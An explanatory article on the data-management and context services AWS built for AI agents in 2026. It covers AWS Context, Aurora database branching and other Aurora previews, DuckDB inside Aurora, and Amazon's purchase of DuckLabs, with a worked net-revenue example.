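# AWS data management and context services for AI agents at re:Invent 2026

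## What AWS announced, and why agents need business data

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, spent the second half of 2026 adapting its databases and data tools to AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps, such as database queries, to finish a task. AWS announced the largest batch of changes at re:Invent, its annual conference in Las Vegas. It made AWS Context generally available, a managed service that maps how a company's data fits together and lets agents search the map to understand the data they retrieve. It also previewed four additions to Aurora, its relational database, which mostly concern how quickly and cheaply agents can get data.

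### The net-revenue question

The finance director of a hypothetical company asks an agent for last quarter's net revenue. The orders table adds up to $1.2 million, but that includes $150,000 of goods that customers returned. It also includes $50,000 of orders from test accounts, which engineers use to check that the payment page works without any money changing hands. If no test order was also counted as a return, subtracting both amounts leaves net revenue of $1.0 million.

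An agent that sees only the orders table answers $1.2 million, which is 20% higher than the correct figure of $1.0 million. An agent that knows about the returns but not the test accounts gets $1.05 million. Neither agent makes a mistake in the arithmetic or in the SQL, the language programs use to query databases. The queries run without errors, and $1.2 million looks as plausible as $1.0 million to a reader who doesn't know the answer.

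A language model is trained on a very large body of text before anyone uses it. That text is enough to establish that net revenue usually means sales less returns and discounts, so a good model would probably look for a returns table. But the training text doesn't include last quarter's orders, which the company never published, or the company's private practice of placing fake orders.

Company-specific information has to reach the model through its context window, the text the model can take into account at one time. The window holds the question, the agent's instructions and the results of any queries so far. A large company's tables, policies and dashboards won't all fit, so a program has to search for material relevant to the question and place it in the window. This step is called retrieval. AWS sells a managed retrieval service for documents and other company knowledge, Amazon Bedrock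 Managed Knowledge Base. According to AWS's roundup of a New York event in June 2026 (AWS, 2026), the service connects to a company's data sources, prepares files in different formats and runs the searches, including those for questions that take several steps.

Retrieval can only find what somebody has recorded. Suppose the search returns the orders table, with columns for the order number, account, amount and date. The agent has complete access to the data, but no column shows which accounts are tests. The rule for identifying them may be on a wiki page, or in the memory of an analyst who has typed the same filter every quarter for years. The agent lacks business context, meaning the definitions, rules and relationships needed to interpret a company's data correctly. Kelly (2026), in *Business context is a “fundamental” requirement for effective AI agents*, defines the term similarly and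 adds operational knowledge.

The simplest remedy is to write the rule into the agent's instructions. With one added line, "subtract returns and leave out test accounts", the invented company's agent would arrive at $1.0 million. AWS argues that hand-written prompts and files are often incomplete, hard to maintain and hard to scale as an organisation changes (Lagonsin, 2026, *AWS launches context graph to help AI agents on data*). For example, if the company runs thirty agents and its engineers start using a new kind of test account, someone has to find and correct thirty sets of instructions. The objection is much weaker for a firm with one agent and a dozen tables, which may need only a well-kept text file.

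### Where the data sits and what describes it

The invented company's orders are first stored in a transactional database, which records each sale as it happens and handles many small reads and writes at once. AWS's Aurora is one such database, with versions compatible with the open-source systems PostgreSQL and MySQL. Older orders usually end up in a data lake, a large, cheap store of files suited to scanning years of records in one pass. On AWS, the lake is typically in Amazon S3, a file storage service. Apache Iceberg is an open format for large tables in this kind of storage, and many query engines can read it. Amazon S3 Tables stores tables in the Iceberg format.

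Answering a question such as "How does last quarter compare with the same quarter five years ago?" requires data from both places. Gillin (2026) explains in *AWS embeds DuckDB in its PostgreSQL DBMS to speed queries* that companies commonly built pipelines to copy records from one to the other, which left them with duplicate data and ongoing work to keep the copies in sync.

Metadata is data that describes other data, such as the fact that the amounts are in US dollars or that the finance team owns the orders table. A data catalog is a searchable inventory of an organization's datasets and their metadata. AWS's data catalog is the Glue Data Catalog. The person in finance who is responsible for the definition of net revenue is a data steward. Lineage is the record of where data came from and what was done to it, so a director who doubts the $1.0 million can trace it back to the orders and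 returns it was calculated from.

An ontology is a formal, agreed set of names, meanings and relationships for the things an organization deals with. Companies can adopt one so that every department uses "net revenue" in the same sense. A context graph is a network whose nodes are datasets, documents, terms and rules, and whose links are the relationships among them. In the example, the term "net revenue" would link to its definition, the definition to the orders and returns tables, and the orders table to the rule on test accounts. An agent that starts from the term can follow the links to everything it must subtract. AWS Context builds and maintains such a graph. In June, AWS also called the graph a knowledge graph, and in its Chinese releases it calls the product Amazon Context.

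Agents also need access to the data. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard through which agents call outside tools and data sources. AWS Identity and Access Management (IAM) controls what each person or program may do in AWS, including whether an agent may read the orders table, but it doesn't affect whether the agent reads the table correctly. Agent memory is information stored from earlier interactions that an agent can use in later ones. If the finance director corrected the $1.2 million answer last quarter, the correction would have to be stored in memory for the agent to use it this quarter.

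### The releases, from June to December 2026

AWS first announced AWS Context at its New York summit in June 2026, but AInauten's summary of the AWS post *Context intelligence for your data and AI agents at scale* listed the service as "coming soon". AWS did release two smaller features. Its post announced the general availability of S3 annotations, which let a company attach business context directly to a stored file. General availability means that AWS offers a service for production use. The second feature lets data teams add business descriptions and glossary terms to tables and columns in the Glue Data Catalog. TechTarget reported it as a preview, which is a trial release, often with limits.

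Caylent, a consultancy that works with AWS, sorts the June products into layers. Annotations describe individual files in storage, the catalog describes tables and columns, and AWS Context uses both to build the organization-wide graph that agents query.

On 26 August Amazon said it had agreed to buy DuckLabs, the Amsterdam company that develops DuckDB, an open-source engine for analytical queries (*AWS to acquire DuckLabs, the Amsterdam-based company behind DuckDB*, 2026). The purchase closed on 31 August, according to Pogorelec's *DuckDB stays open source while the team behind it goes to work* (2026). It did not include the DuckDB project, which remains free software under an independent foundation, as the engine's creators, Raasveldt and Mühleisen, told users in *DuckLabs to Join AWS, Projects to Remain Open Source* (2026). On 30 September AWS put DuckDB inside Aurora PostgreSQL, so that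 one query can combine live orders with historical data in the data lake.

re:Invent opened on 30 November, as the Japanese trade site クラウド Watch reported in *AWS、エージェント型AIを支えるデータ基盤を拡充* (2026). The four Aurora previews followed on 2 December, and Gillin (2026), in *AWS adapts its Aurora database to the demands of AI agents*, describes each of them. Database branching gives an agent its own writable copy of a production database. It relies on copy-on-write, which means sharing stored data between copies and storing separately only what each copy changes. The other three concern packing many small databases together, managing many clusters as one, and feeding live records into Iceberg tables. The same day brought Anthropic's Claude models to customers' own data centers, as Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced.

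AWS Context became generally available that week, according to Lagonsin's report and AWS's Chinese press release, *Amazon Context正式可用，并支持免费创建上下文图谱*. Both list ontologies among the features still in preview. The table also includes Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for building and running agents. AWS had already announced its general availability in *Make agents a reality with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

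| Service or feature | What it does | Status in early December 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Context | Builds a context graph of a company's data and lets agents search it | Generally available | Lagonsin; AWS |
| Ontologies in AWS Context | Bring in a company's own agreed names and meanings | Preview | Lagonsin; AWS |
| Snowflake and Databricks catalogs in AWS Context | Add descriptions of data held with two rival data companies | Preview | Lagonsin |
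| Wider metadata and lineage discovery in Glue | Gathers descriptions and origins of data from more services | Preview | Lagonsin |
| AWS Context for code | Lets software agents reason over code repositories | Promised for early 2027 | Lagonsin |
| Business context and semantic search in Glue Data Catalog | Adds business descriptions to tables and columns and finds data by meaning | Preview when announced in June 2026 | AInauten; Caylent |
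| Amazon S3 annotations | Attach up to 1 GB of searchable context to a stored file | Generally available | AWS |
| Aurora database branching (PostgreSQL) | Makes isolated, writable copies of a database | Preview | Gillin |
| Aurora data groups (PostgreSQL) | Pack more than 1,000 tenants or databases into one cluster | Preview | Gillin |
| Aurora database cluster groups (MySQL) | Manage hundreds of clusters as one; a PostgreSQL version is planned | Preview | Gillin |
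| Aurora replication to Iceberg | Continuously copies live records into Iceberg tables | Preview | Gillin |
| DuckDB in Aurora PostgreSQL | Queries live and historical data together | Announced 30 September 2026 | Gillin |
| Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base | Retrieves company documents for agents | Announced June 2026 | AWS |
| Bedrock AgentCore | Provides a platform for building and running agents | Generally available | AWS |

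A team that wants to put an agent into production this month can therefore rely on the basic context graph and the file annotations. Anything that depends on branching, or on an ontology inside the graph, is still in trial.

### AWS's reasons

Swami Sivasubramanian, AWS's vice president of agentic AI, made the main argument in the 2 December keynote, saying that relational databases can't keep up with the speed agents need and concluding that "your database is the new bottleneck" (Albertson, 2026, *AWS builds out AI strategy with data management, context and on-prem Anthropic*). A day earlier, chief executive Matt Garman had told the conference that agents were becoming "the super users of data" (Albertson, 2026, *Agents at the center*).

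A human analyst sends a query, looks at the result and decides what to ask next, so the analyst's attention limits the load on the database. In *AWS CEO Matt Garman reveals the next cloud platform shift*, Furrier (2026) describes how an agent can split one task into hundreds or thousands of queries, run them at the same time, look for gaps in the results and start again. An agent asked why net revenue fell might check every region, product line and customer group at once.

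Coding agents make a fresh copy of the code for each version they try, and Ganapathy Krishnamoorthy, AWS's vice president of database services, told Gillin that they need an equally quick and cheap copy of the database. AWS also expects companies to run more experiments now that AI makes applications cheaper to write, and many of those experiments won't justify their own database infrastructure. Esra Kayabali, an AWS solutions architect whom Gillin quotes, explained the addition of DuckDB to Aurora by arguing that nobody can predict which datasets an agent will need and copy them all into place beforehand.

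AWS has a commercial interest in this argument. It charges for the computing that its databases use, so it earns more from a customer whose agents send a thousand queries where an analyst sent ten. The argument is plausible for the heavy parallel workloads that Furrier describes, and for coding agents that wait on test databases. It is much weaker for an agent that answers one finance question at a time, which may spend several seconds on the model's reasoning for every few milliseconds it spends on a simple lookup. Companies can check whether the database is a bottleneck by logging how long their agents wait for it and how long they wait for the model. Those that do find a bottleneck have alternatives to AWS, since other PostgreSQL providers already offered branching, as Gillin notes.

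A faster database would return the $1.2 million figure sooner, but it wouldn't help with the net-revenue question. For that problem, AWS points to business context. Kelly reports that Sivasubramanian, in the same keynote, called it one of the most pressing challenges for companies that use agents. Krishnamoorthy made a similar point in June, in an interview with 李 (2026) in *Agentic AI时代的数据库该如何布局？*. He said that data is what ultimately sets a company apart, and that having all of it available as context has a decisive effect on how accurate agents are. The article goes further and presents it as settled in the industry that data, rather than models or computing power, keeps agents from moving past trials. The interview took place at AWS's own summit in China, so the article is weak evidence of an industry-wide view.

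The invented example supports the argument for context better than the executives do, but only up to a point. No model can learn the test-account rule from a table that doesn't contain it. Still, a capable agent might notice that $50,000 of orders came from addresses at the company's own domain and ask someone about them. How much a context service adds therefore depends on how much a good agent could work out without one, which would need to be measured.

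AWS also has a longer-term commercial reason. DBTA's *AWS Context Streamlines Intelligence for AI Agents* quotes the company as saying in June that "Context is the data lake for AI agents". In explaining its purchase of DuckLabs, AWS traced its data business back twenty years to S3 and the data lakes customers built on it, and named agents as a new reason company data matters. Customers who kept their files in S3 had good reason to buy AWS's query engines too, and a context graph could likewise encourage them to use more AWS services. AWS creates and stores the graph free of charge for data in its own supported services, including Aurora, DynamoDB, Redshift and S3 Tables, but data in Snowflake requires a catalog connection that is still in preview.

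## Giving agents isolated copies of a production database

Coding agents are the strongest use case for the quick, cheap database copies that AWS is promoting. Suppose the invented company's engineers want the database to record which orders are tests, so analysts don't have to remember the filter. They give the job to three coding agents. One adds a column to the orders table, another creates a separate table of test accounts, and a third moves the test orders out of the orders table. Each agent writes a migration, a script that changes a database's structure or contents, and then runs the company's checkout and reporting code against the result.

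The agents' code is easy to keep separate because Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, gives each agent its own branch, so three versions of one file can exist at once. The database is harder to separate. If all three agents use the same staging database (a shared copy for testing), one agent may remove the rows that another is trying to label, and the second agent's test then fails for a reason unrelated to its code. *AWS CodeBuild経由でAmazon Auroraのデータベースブランチを作り、マイグレーションと自動テストしてみた* (兼安, 2026) points out that Kiro Crew, a tool for running several agents in parallel, can put each session's files in a separate folder, but the sessions still share databases, ports and outside services.

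Human teams have this problem too, and they usually take turns. That is tolerable when people change the database a few times a week, but much less tolerable when agents produce a new version every few minutes.

A simple fix is to give every version an empty database. AWS now does this in Amplify, its service for hosting web applications, where each Git branch gets a PostgreSQL database with the right tables and no rows. An empty database is fine for checking that the new checkout page works, but it won't reveal that some old orders have no account number and will break the migration. GeekRadar's *The new AWS Amplify gives every preview a database* (2026) makes a similar point with a ticket-booking app, where a rehearsal with two bookings can test the seat-selection logic but gives little idea of how long a change to two million bookings will take. To test for problems like these, each agent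 needs its own writable copy of something close to the production data.

### How a branch shares data with its parent

An Aurora cluster is a set of database servers attached to one storage volume. The volume stores data in pages, which are small, fixed-size blocks of rows. A new database branch points to the pages of its parent, the cluster it came from, and has no pages of its own.

AWS's older cloning feature also uses copy-on-write, which AWS's *Cloning a volume for an Amazon Aurora DB cluster* illustrates with a database of four pages. At first, the original and the copy both point to pages 1, 2, 3 and 4. When a program changes page 4 of the copy, Aurora writes a new version of that page for the copy and keeps the old one for the original. When a customer's order changes page 1 of the original, Aurora writes a new version for the original and keeps the old one for the copy, so changes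 to either database don't appear in the other.

Branches can use much less storage than full copies. Giving 20 agents full copies of a 1,000 GB database adds 20,000 GB. If each agent instead has a branch and changes 0.5% of its pages, each branch adds 5 GB, for a total of 100 GB.

This estimate assumes that the changed rows are stored together. Aurora stores a new version of a whole page even if the agent changed only one row on it. Suppose a page holds 40 rows and an agent updates 0.5% of all rows, scattered at random. About 82% of pages (0.995^40) would contain no updated rows. The other 18% would change, so each branch would store about 180 GB and the twenty would store about 3,600 GB. That is still less than a fifth of the space for full copies, but 36 times the first estimate.

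The way PostgreSQL writes changes increases storage use further. When a program updates a row, PostgreSQL writes a new version of the row, sometimes on a different page, and may have to update the indexes as well. Some migrations, such as most changes to a column's data type, rewrite an entire table. A team can't predict storage use from the number of rows an agent plans to change, so it is better to run one typical migration and check the bill.

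Writes to the production database also add to the storage total. AWS notes that changes on either side of a clone take extra space, because Aurora has to keep the old page for one side and a new page for the other. The same should be true of branches, so a branch that an agent abandoned three weeks ago could still require Aurora to store old pages of a busy orders table.

Each branch also has its own compute and network address, so a heavy query on a branch doesn't take processor time away from the checkout. A branch's compute is always serverless, even if the parent runs on fixed-size servers. Aurora adjusts the branch's capacity to the load and reduces it to zero when nobody is using the branch. Customers pay the usual Aurora Serverless rates for the compute they use and for storing changed data, with no separate charge for branching.

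AWS says a branch takes about a minute to create, according to Gillin. Most of that minute is probably spent starting the server. When AWS introduced cloning, it gave the example of a 2 TB database that had taken an hour to restore from a snapshot but took about five minutes to clone, with most of the five minutes spent setting up the new instance. Pointing to existing pages takes about as long for a large database as for a small one.

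Every branch must have an expiry time, after which AWS deletes it. Until then the customer pays for its storage, even when it is using no computing capacity, so 兼安 advises deleting branches as soon as the work is done. In the set-up he tested, each GitHub pull request (a proposed code change awaiting review) starts a job on AWS CodeBuild, a service that builds and tests software. The job creates a branch, applies the migration, runs the automated tests and cleans up. Agents can also create and manage branches directly through AWS's MCP server or its Kiro development environment.

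### Limits of the preview

兼安 links to AWS's documentation for the main limits. Branching requires PostgreSQL 17 or later and is available only in AWS's Ohio, Frankfurt and Mumbai regions. A cluster can have up to 50 branches and an account up to 2,000, and each branch can last from 1 hour to 90 days. Gillin also gives the limit of 50 per cluster and says customers can have it raised.

A branch is also much less robust than a production database. *亚马逊云科技推出Aurora PostgreSQL 分支，重塑开发测试效率的新利器* (李, 2026) reports that it runs on a single computing instance, with no automatic backups, service guarantee or failover to another data center. Users can't change a branch's settings after creating it. None of this matters much for a test that lasts an hour, but it would matter if colleagues came to rely on an application that began as an experiment.

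兼安 found two more restrictions while testing. Aurora can't create a branch if the parent has the Data API enabled, which lets programs run SQL through web requests. It also can't create one if the parent is encrypted with a key from AWS's Key Management Service (KMS). The KMS restriction may well exclude more companies than the 50-branch limit does, since businesses with strict security rules often manage their encryption keys through KMS.

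Such a company could load suitable data into a separate database, set it up without a KMS key if its rules allow that, and branch from there. 兼安 recommends branching from a database other than production in any case, which is sensible partly because branches inherit the parent's users, permissions and masking rules. But a separate parent makes branching less appealing, because someone has to keep it up to date and it takes more storage. In the 1,000 GB example, it could need another 1,000 GB, ten times what the twenty branches add by the first estimate.

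### Choosing a branch, a clone or a blue/green deployment

AWS already had two other ways to copy an Aurora database. A clone is a full, separate cluster that initially shares pages with the original. A blue/green deployment is a staging environment that keeps receiving changes from production until the company switches live traffic to it.

| | Branch | Clone | Blue/green deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
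| Best suited to | Testing one proposed change | Longer tests and analysis | Putting a major change into production |
| Computing | One serverless instance | Instances the customer chooses, with optional read replicas | A staging copy of the production environment |
| Production's later changes | Do not reach it | Do not reach it | Continue to reach it |
| How it ends | AWS deletes it at expiry | The customer deletes it | Live traffic moves to it |

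The three agents working on test orders should each use a branch. If the engineers then want to know whether the winning design slows down the quarterly report, they need a clone, because they can run it on the same type of server as production. A blue/green deployment would suit upgrading the whole database to a new major version of PostgreSQL.

Clones are a poor substitute for branches when there are many agents. AWS allows up to 15 copy-on-write clones, and the next one is a full copy, so the sixteenth agent's clone of the 1,000 GB database would take another 1,000 GB. Clones also don't expire on their own, so an agent that crashes during its task leaves behind a cluster that somebody has to find and remove.

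A company that can't use the branching preview because of its region or PostgreSQL version can get most of the same benefit from clones if it runs only a few agents. It would need a script to delete old clones.

### How AWS's version compares with its rivals'

Krishnamoorthy, the AWS vice president, told Gillin that AWS's branching differs from other PostgreSQL providers' in its automated lifecycle management and Aurora's underlying infrastructure. He stressed that each branch is a full Aurora serverless instance. It also inherits the parent's security policies and receives patches when AWS updates the production database.

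Neon, a PostgreSQL provider owned by the data company Databricks, offers the same automatic deletion as AWS and described it in *Branch expiration* no later than November 2025. The Neon console deletes a new branch after one day unless the user chooses otherwise. Agents more often use the command line, which sets no default, so their branches stay unless someone sets an expiry time. Neon's reasons for adding expiry included agents that create thousands of branches and developers who forget to delete theirs.

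Lakebase, the Databricks database service, lets users set an expiry on a branch up to 30 days ahead and extend it later, according to Databricks' *Manage branches*. Appwrite, which sells tools for building applications, requires an expiry, as AWS does, and sets a maximum of seven days. A compulsory expiry is safer for agents, which may create a branch and never return to it.

Separate compute is common too. Databricks gives each Lakebase branch its own address and compute that scales to zero when idle. Xata, another provider, hibernates idle branches and wakes them on the next query. Automatic patching is closer to a real difference between AWS and other providers, though Neon also updates its compute automatically, up to a certain size (Soto, 2026, *What's new with the Neon backend*), and lets paying customers choose when. AWS ties a branch's patches to production's, which should help keep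 a test on the same software version as the live database, though a team could also check the version number itself.

AWS seems to be behind on speed. Xata's *Instant Postgres branching* says that creating a branch takes about three seconds for a parent of any size. An agent that needs a fresh branch for each of 30 consecutive attempts would wait about half an hour with Aurora and a minute and a half with Xata, based on the vendors' own figures. The difference hardly matters if each round of tests takes twenty minutes, and an agent could avoid most of the wait by creating the next branch while a test is still running.

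Providers also differ in what a new branch contains. Supabase's preview branches, according to its competitor Neon, start with the table structure and sample data, much like Amplify's databases. A second kind of Supabase branch, still in public alpha, can copy production data, but it requires a paid add-on and a larger disk. Neon, Lakebase and Xata branches share the parent's data through copy-on-write.

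Storage is harder to compare. Databricks says that changing 50 MB of a 500 GB database adds roughly 50 MB of storage. The page arithmetic for Aurora may not apply to Lakebase, because Soto describes Lakebase as built on PostgreSQL's log of changes, which might need less storage for scattered updates. A buyer could compare the two services by running the same migration on both and measuring the storage afterwards.

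Krishnamoorthy's claim looks weak as a statement about features. The better argument for AWS's version is that many companies already keep their production data in Aurora. To use Neon's branches, they would have to move the live database to Neon or keep a second copy there in sync, which is a lot of work just to get better tests. Someone starting a new application doesn't have that reason to wait for AWS's preview in three regions.

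### Data groups and database cluster groups

Branches are temporary, but some of the applications that agents write will stay in use, and each of those needs a permanent database. Most of these databases will be small. A company with 300 internal tools, each used by a few people, wouldn't want to run 300 database clusters.

Data groups let a company keep all its tenants in a single Aurora PostgreSQL cluster. A tenant is a customer, team or application whose data must stay separate from the others'. AWS says one cluster can hold more than 1,000 tenants or databases this way. A PostgreSQL cluster could already hold many databases, but they normally share one encryption key, and restoring one to an earlier state usually means restoring the whole cluster somewhere else and copying the data back. Each data group has its own key, and the company can restore or move one group without affecting the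 others.

Suppose an agent's faulty script wipes the records of one tool on Tuesday morning. The company could restore that tool's data group to its state on Monday night while the other 299 tools keep running. If another tool becomes popular, the company can move it to a dedicated cluster, which Gillin reports takes seconds. AWS also presents data groups as a remedy for noisy neighbors, tenants whose heavy use slows down everyone else. This claim most needs testing under load, because agents produce the kind of sudden bursts that cause the problem.

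If the separate encryption keys for data groups come from KMS, the restriction that 兼安 found could rule out branching a cluster that uses data groups during the preview. It is worth asking AWS how the keys work before planning to combine the two features.

Database cluster groups are for companies whose workload has outgrown one cluster. A large retailer might split its customers among 200 clusters, and its engineers would have to upgrade and back up each one, while its applications would have to track which cluster holds each customer's data. A cluster group lets the engineers coordinate maintenance, upgrades, backups and recovery across hundreds of clusters and still control each one separately. A routing layer sends every query to the cluster that holds the relevant data, so an agent can look up any customer's orders through a single address.

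Cluster groups currently work only with Aurora MySQL, and branching and data groups work only with Aurora PostgreSQL, so customers cannot yet use all three on the same database.

### Where tests on a branch go wrong

The easiest mistake to make with a branch is to use it for speed tests, which 李 advises against. A branch that has just restarted after scaling to zero has little or nothing in memory and must fetch pages from storage, while a busy production database keeps its recent orders in memory. The quarterly report might take ten seconds on the branch and two in production. It could just as easily run faster on the branch, because no customers are competing with the agent for computing capacity.

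Comparisons between branches can also mislead. If one agent creates its branch at 10:00 and another at 11:00, the second branch contains an extra hour of orders, so the two versions of the revenue report will differ even if both are correct. 李 recommends starting from a controlled dataset when results must be directly comparable. A separate parent database that changes only once a night would provide one. 李 also warns that later changes to the parent's parameters may still reach a branch, so a test could start behaving differently even though nobody touched the branch.

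When a branch expires, the evidence of why a migration failed is deleted with it. If an agent sets its branch to expire after one hour and the migration fails on Friday evening, an engineer who investigates on Monday can't inspect the half-changed tables or the record that caused the failure. 李 recommends attaching the migration's version, the test results and the diagnostic information to the pull request. It would also help if the test script saved the rows that caused the failure, provided they contain nothing sensitive, or if branches with failed tests had a longer expiry.

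The most serious mistake is to release a migration just because it passed its tests on a branch. Many migrations lock a table while they change it. If one locks the orders table for 40 seconds on a branch, it delays no one, because nobody is waiting to use the table. In production at midday, every customer who tries to pay during those 40 seconds has to wait. An agent that checks only whether the migration finished and the tests passed would report success in both cases.

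A branch isolates only the database. If the code under test sends confirmation emails and the branch holds real customers' addresses, an agent testing a refund may email them unless engineers have disconnected the email service. Calls to payment providers and delivery companies carry the same risk.

李 therefore advises teams to keep the decision to deploy separate from the branch test. For the test-orders change, an engineer would want to know how to undo the migration, how long it locks the table, and whether it works for orders that arrived after the agent made its branch.

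## Letting agents query live and historical data together

A branch gives an agent a copy of the live database, but companies often keep older records elsewhere. Suppose the finance director asks how this quarter's sales compare with sales in the same quarter of each of the past five years. If the example company moves orders from Aurora to files in its S3 data lake after each quarter ends, the agent needs data from both.

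A company this small could stop moving its orders. At an average of $60 an order, $1.2 million a quarter is 20,000 orders, or 400,000 over five years. PostgreSQL can add those up in about a second, though a retailer with billions of rows would have the problem.

### Why old and new records end up apart

Aurora stores each order's details together in one row. That suits a checkout, which looks up or changes one order at a time. It is wasteful for adding up five years of sales, because the database has to read every customer's address to get the amounts.

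Parquet, a common file format in data lakes, stores each column's values together, so a program can read only the columns it needs. The pricing page for *Amazon Athena*, AWS's service that runs SQL on files in S3, gives an example of the savings. Athena charges $5 for each terabyte (TB) it reads. A query on one column of a 3 TB text file with four equal-sized columns costs $15, because Athena has to read the whole file. Converting the file to compressed Parquet shrinks it to 1 TB, and Athena reads only the quarter it needs, for $1.25.

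Parquet is a poor format for a checkout, though, because a program can't change one order in a file without writing new data elsewhere. So companies run both systems and build pipelines between them. *Extract data from Amazon Aurora MySQL to Amazon S3 Tables* (2026), a summary of an AWS tutorial, describes a fairly simple one with a processing job in AWS Glue, private network connections, a password store and a template that sets everything up. If such a job runs each night, a return made at 9 a.m. doesn't reach the lake until the next day. Someone also has to fix the job when a developer renames a column.

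Running the job more often can also slow queries, because each run adds small files. MotherDuck's *Why DuckDB 2.0 is faster* reports that an early version of DuckDB 2.0 took 3.9 seconds to read one column from 23 large Parquet files, 13.6 GB in total, and 3.3 seconds to read 30 files of about 1 MB each. The small files took nearly as long despite holding far less data, because DuckDB makes separate requests to S3 for every file. Pipelines therefore need compaction, which merges small files into larger ones.

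### Copying changes into Iceberg tables

One of the Aurora previews from re:Invent handles this copying by continuously replicating live records into Iceberg tables. Such replication usually starts with a full copy and then sends each later change. AWS's *Amazon Data Firehose supports continuous replication of database changes* (2024) describes an earlier service that works this way.

When a customer returns an $80 jacket, Aurora records the return, and the replication service writes the change to the Iceberg copy. If an agent queries that day's net revenue, Athena reads the copy and calculates the total on its own machines, so the query puts no load on Aurora. If the query runs before the change has arrived, the total is $80 too high.

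Older AWS services give a rough idea of the delay. Replication from Aurora PostgreSQL to Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, makes data available within seconds, according to *Amazon Aurora PostgreSQL zero-ETL integration with Amazon Redshift now generally available* (2024). A team trying the new preview can measure its delay by adding a time-stamped test row to Aurora every minute and checking when each appears in the Iceberg table. The customer pays for S3 requests, storage of the second copy and whichever engine runs the queries. The team can also ask AWS what the replication itself will cost after the preview.

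The preview is less new than the re:Invent announcement might suggest. Aurora PostgreSQL customers have been able to replicate data to an Iceberg-compatible store since 2025 (AWS, *Amazon Aurora PostgreSQL zero-ETL integration with Amazon SageMaker is now available*), so a company that avoids previews already has an alternative.

### Reading the data lake from inside Aurora

The other approach leaves the old orders in S3 and has Aurora read them when a query needs them. Aurora PostgreSQL does this with DuckDB, an analytical engine that runs inside another program, so it needs no server of its own.

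Many older engines pass one row at a time through each step of a query, and the processor spends much of its time moving between steps. DuckDB passes about 2,000 values from a column at a time, a batch small enough to stay in the processor's fast built-in memory. All Things Distributed's *DuckDB and the changing physics of analytics* (2026) traces the technique to research in Amsterdam that exploited the shift in the bottleneck from disks to processors.

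Before the agent can answer the director's question this way, an engineer creates a foreign table in Aurora, a definition that points to data stored elsewhere. The agent then sends Aurora one SQL query. Aurora reads this quarter's orders from its own storage, while DuckDB, running within Aurora, fetches only the relevant columns and rows from S3. Aurora combines the two and returns one result. Gillin describes a demonstration in which Kayabali joined seven days of live transactions to five years of history in a Parquet file, and Aurora detected the file's columns automatically.

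The live data in the answer is completely up to date and includes uncommitted writes, presumably those made in the same session. The historical data is only as current as the files in S3, and somebody still has to put the old orders there.

According to *What Amazon buying DuckDB's makers means for Aurora users* (Owen, 2026), AWS charges no separate fee. Customers pay for the extra Aurora computing and the S3 requests. Aurora reports how many rows a query scanned, how many bytes it read from S3 and how often it found the data in its cache, which should make an expensive query easy to spot. For lookups that must finish in a few milliseconds, such as a fraud check during payment, AWS suggests copying the necessary records into ordinary Aurora tables.

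### Choosing between replication and direct query

| | Replication to Iceberg | DuckDB inside Aurora PostgreSQL |
|---|---|---|
| Where the query runs | Athena or another engine outside Aurora | Aurora |
| Age of the newest orders | As old as the replication delay | Current |
| What the customer pays for | A second copy in S3, S3 requests and the query engine | Extra Aurora computing and S3 requests |
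| Main risk | Answers from a stale copy | A slower checkout |
| Status | Preview | Announced 30 September 2026 |

A reasonable rule is to query directly if minute-old data could cause a mistake, and to replicate if agents will scan recent orders heavily. The finance director's comparison works with either. An agent that approves refunds needs live rows, because a stale copy may not show that a colleague refunded the same order 20 seconds ago. Thirty agents looking for sales trends all day should use the replica.

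A query that scans five years of orders can slow the checkout because both use Aurora's processor and memory. A serverless cluster can add capacity, at extra cost. Where possible, engineers should send such queries to a read replica, a second Aurora server that handles no writes, and set a time limit after which the database cancels them.

Companies can also use both methods, with replication filling the lake and DuckDB adding the latest rows, but an agent may then count some orders twice. If the last seven days' orders, worth $90,000, are in both Aurora and the Iceberg copy, an agent that adds the two sources together reports gross sales of $1.29 million instead of $1.2 million. To prevent this, the query needs a cutoff date so that it takes earlier orders from the lake and later ones from Aurora.

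Replicas can be inconsistent with each other as well as late. Iceberg normally saves changes one table at a time, so the copy of the orders table might run to 14:05 while the copy of the returns table stops at 14:02. Net revenue would include three minutes of sales but not the returns from those minutes. This gap hardly matters for a quarterly figure but could matter for a fraud alert. An agent can at least state the time at which the data in its least current table ends.

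### The DuckLabs purchase

Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS CEO ‘Excited’ DuckLabs Acquisition Will Drive Analytics* that Amazon didn't disclose what it paid for DuckLabs. AWS explained its interest by saying that more than 90% of the world's data queries run on a terabyte or less, and that systems built for hundreds of terabytes are poorly suited to them. It also argues that agents, much like people, try small queries before deciding what to look for.

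DuckDB, its extensions and the related project DuckLake remain under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code. DuckDB's founders, Raasveldt and Mühleisen, also promised an advisory board through which outside users can influence the projects. They keep control of DuckDB's technical direction, but now as AWS employees.

The license protects existing code but doesn't require AWS to publish new work immediately. DuckDB Scales, the first big addition since the purchase, is an extension that spreads one query across many machines, and it is available only in Athena for now. DuckDB (2026) plans an open-source release in the first half of 2027. Until then, rivals such as MotherDuck, which sells DuckDB as a managed service, can't offer the extension.

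### DuckDB in Athena, Redshift and EMR

AWS's *Release notes* (2026) list the preview of Athena powered by DuckDB on 1 December, in five regions: Northern Virginia, Ohio, Oregon, Ireland and Tokyo. General availability is due in 2027. Athena's current engine, version 3, is based on Trino, an open-source system for querying large datasets. *DuckDB Scales. Who Should Be Worried?* (Mullins, 2026) reports that DuckDB is already the default in the preview regions for new workgroups, which Athena uses to organize users and their settings. A team that creates a workgroup this month should therefore check which engine it uses.

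The two engines use different SQL dialects, so an agent's saved queries may fail on the new one. AWS provides a migration agent that finds such queries, explains the problem and helps rewrite them. The preview also lacks federated queries, which reach data outside S3. Athena can use managed connectors to query a live PostgreSQL database, which provides a third way to join old and new orders, but for now this requires version 3.

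AWS also plans to bring the engine to Redshift and to EMR, its service for running large-scale processing tools such as Apache Spark. According to LeMagIT's *AWS dope ses services à DuckDB pour accélérer les requêtes IA* (2026), DuckDB should be in all of AWS's data services during 2027. For now, an extension lets DuckDB connect to Redshift from outside.

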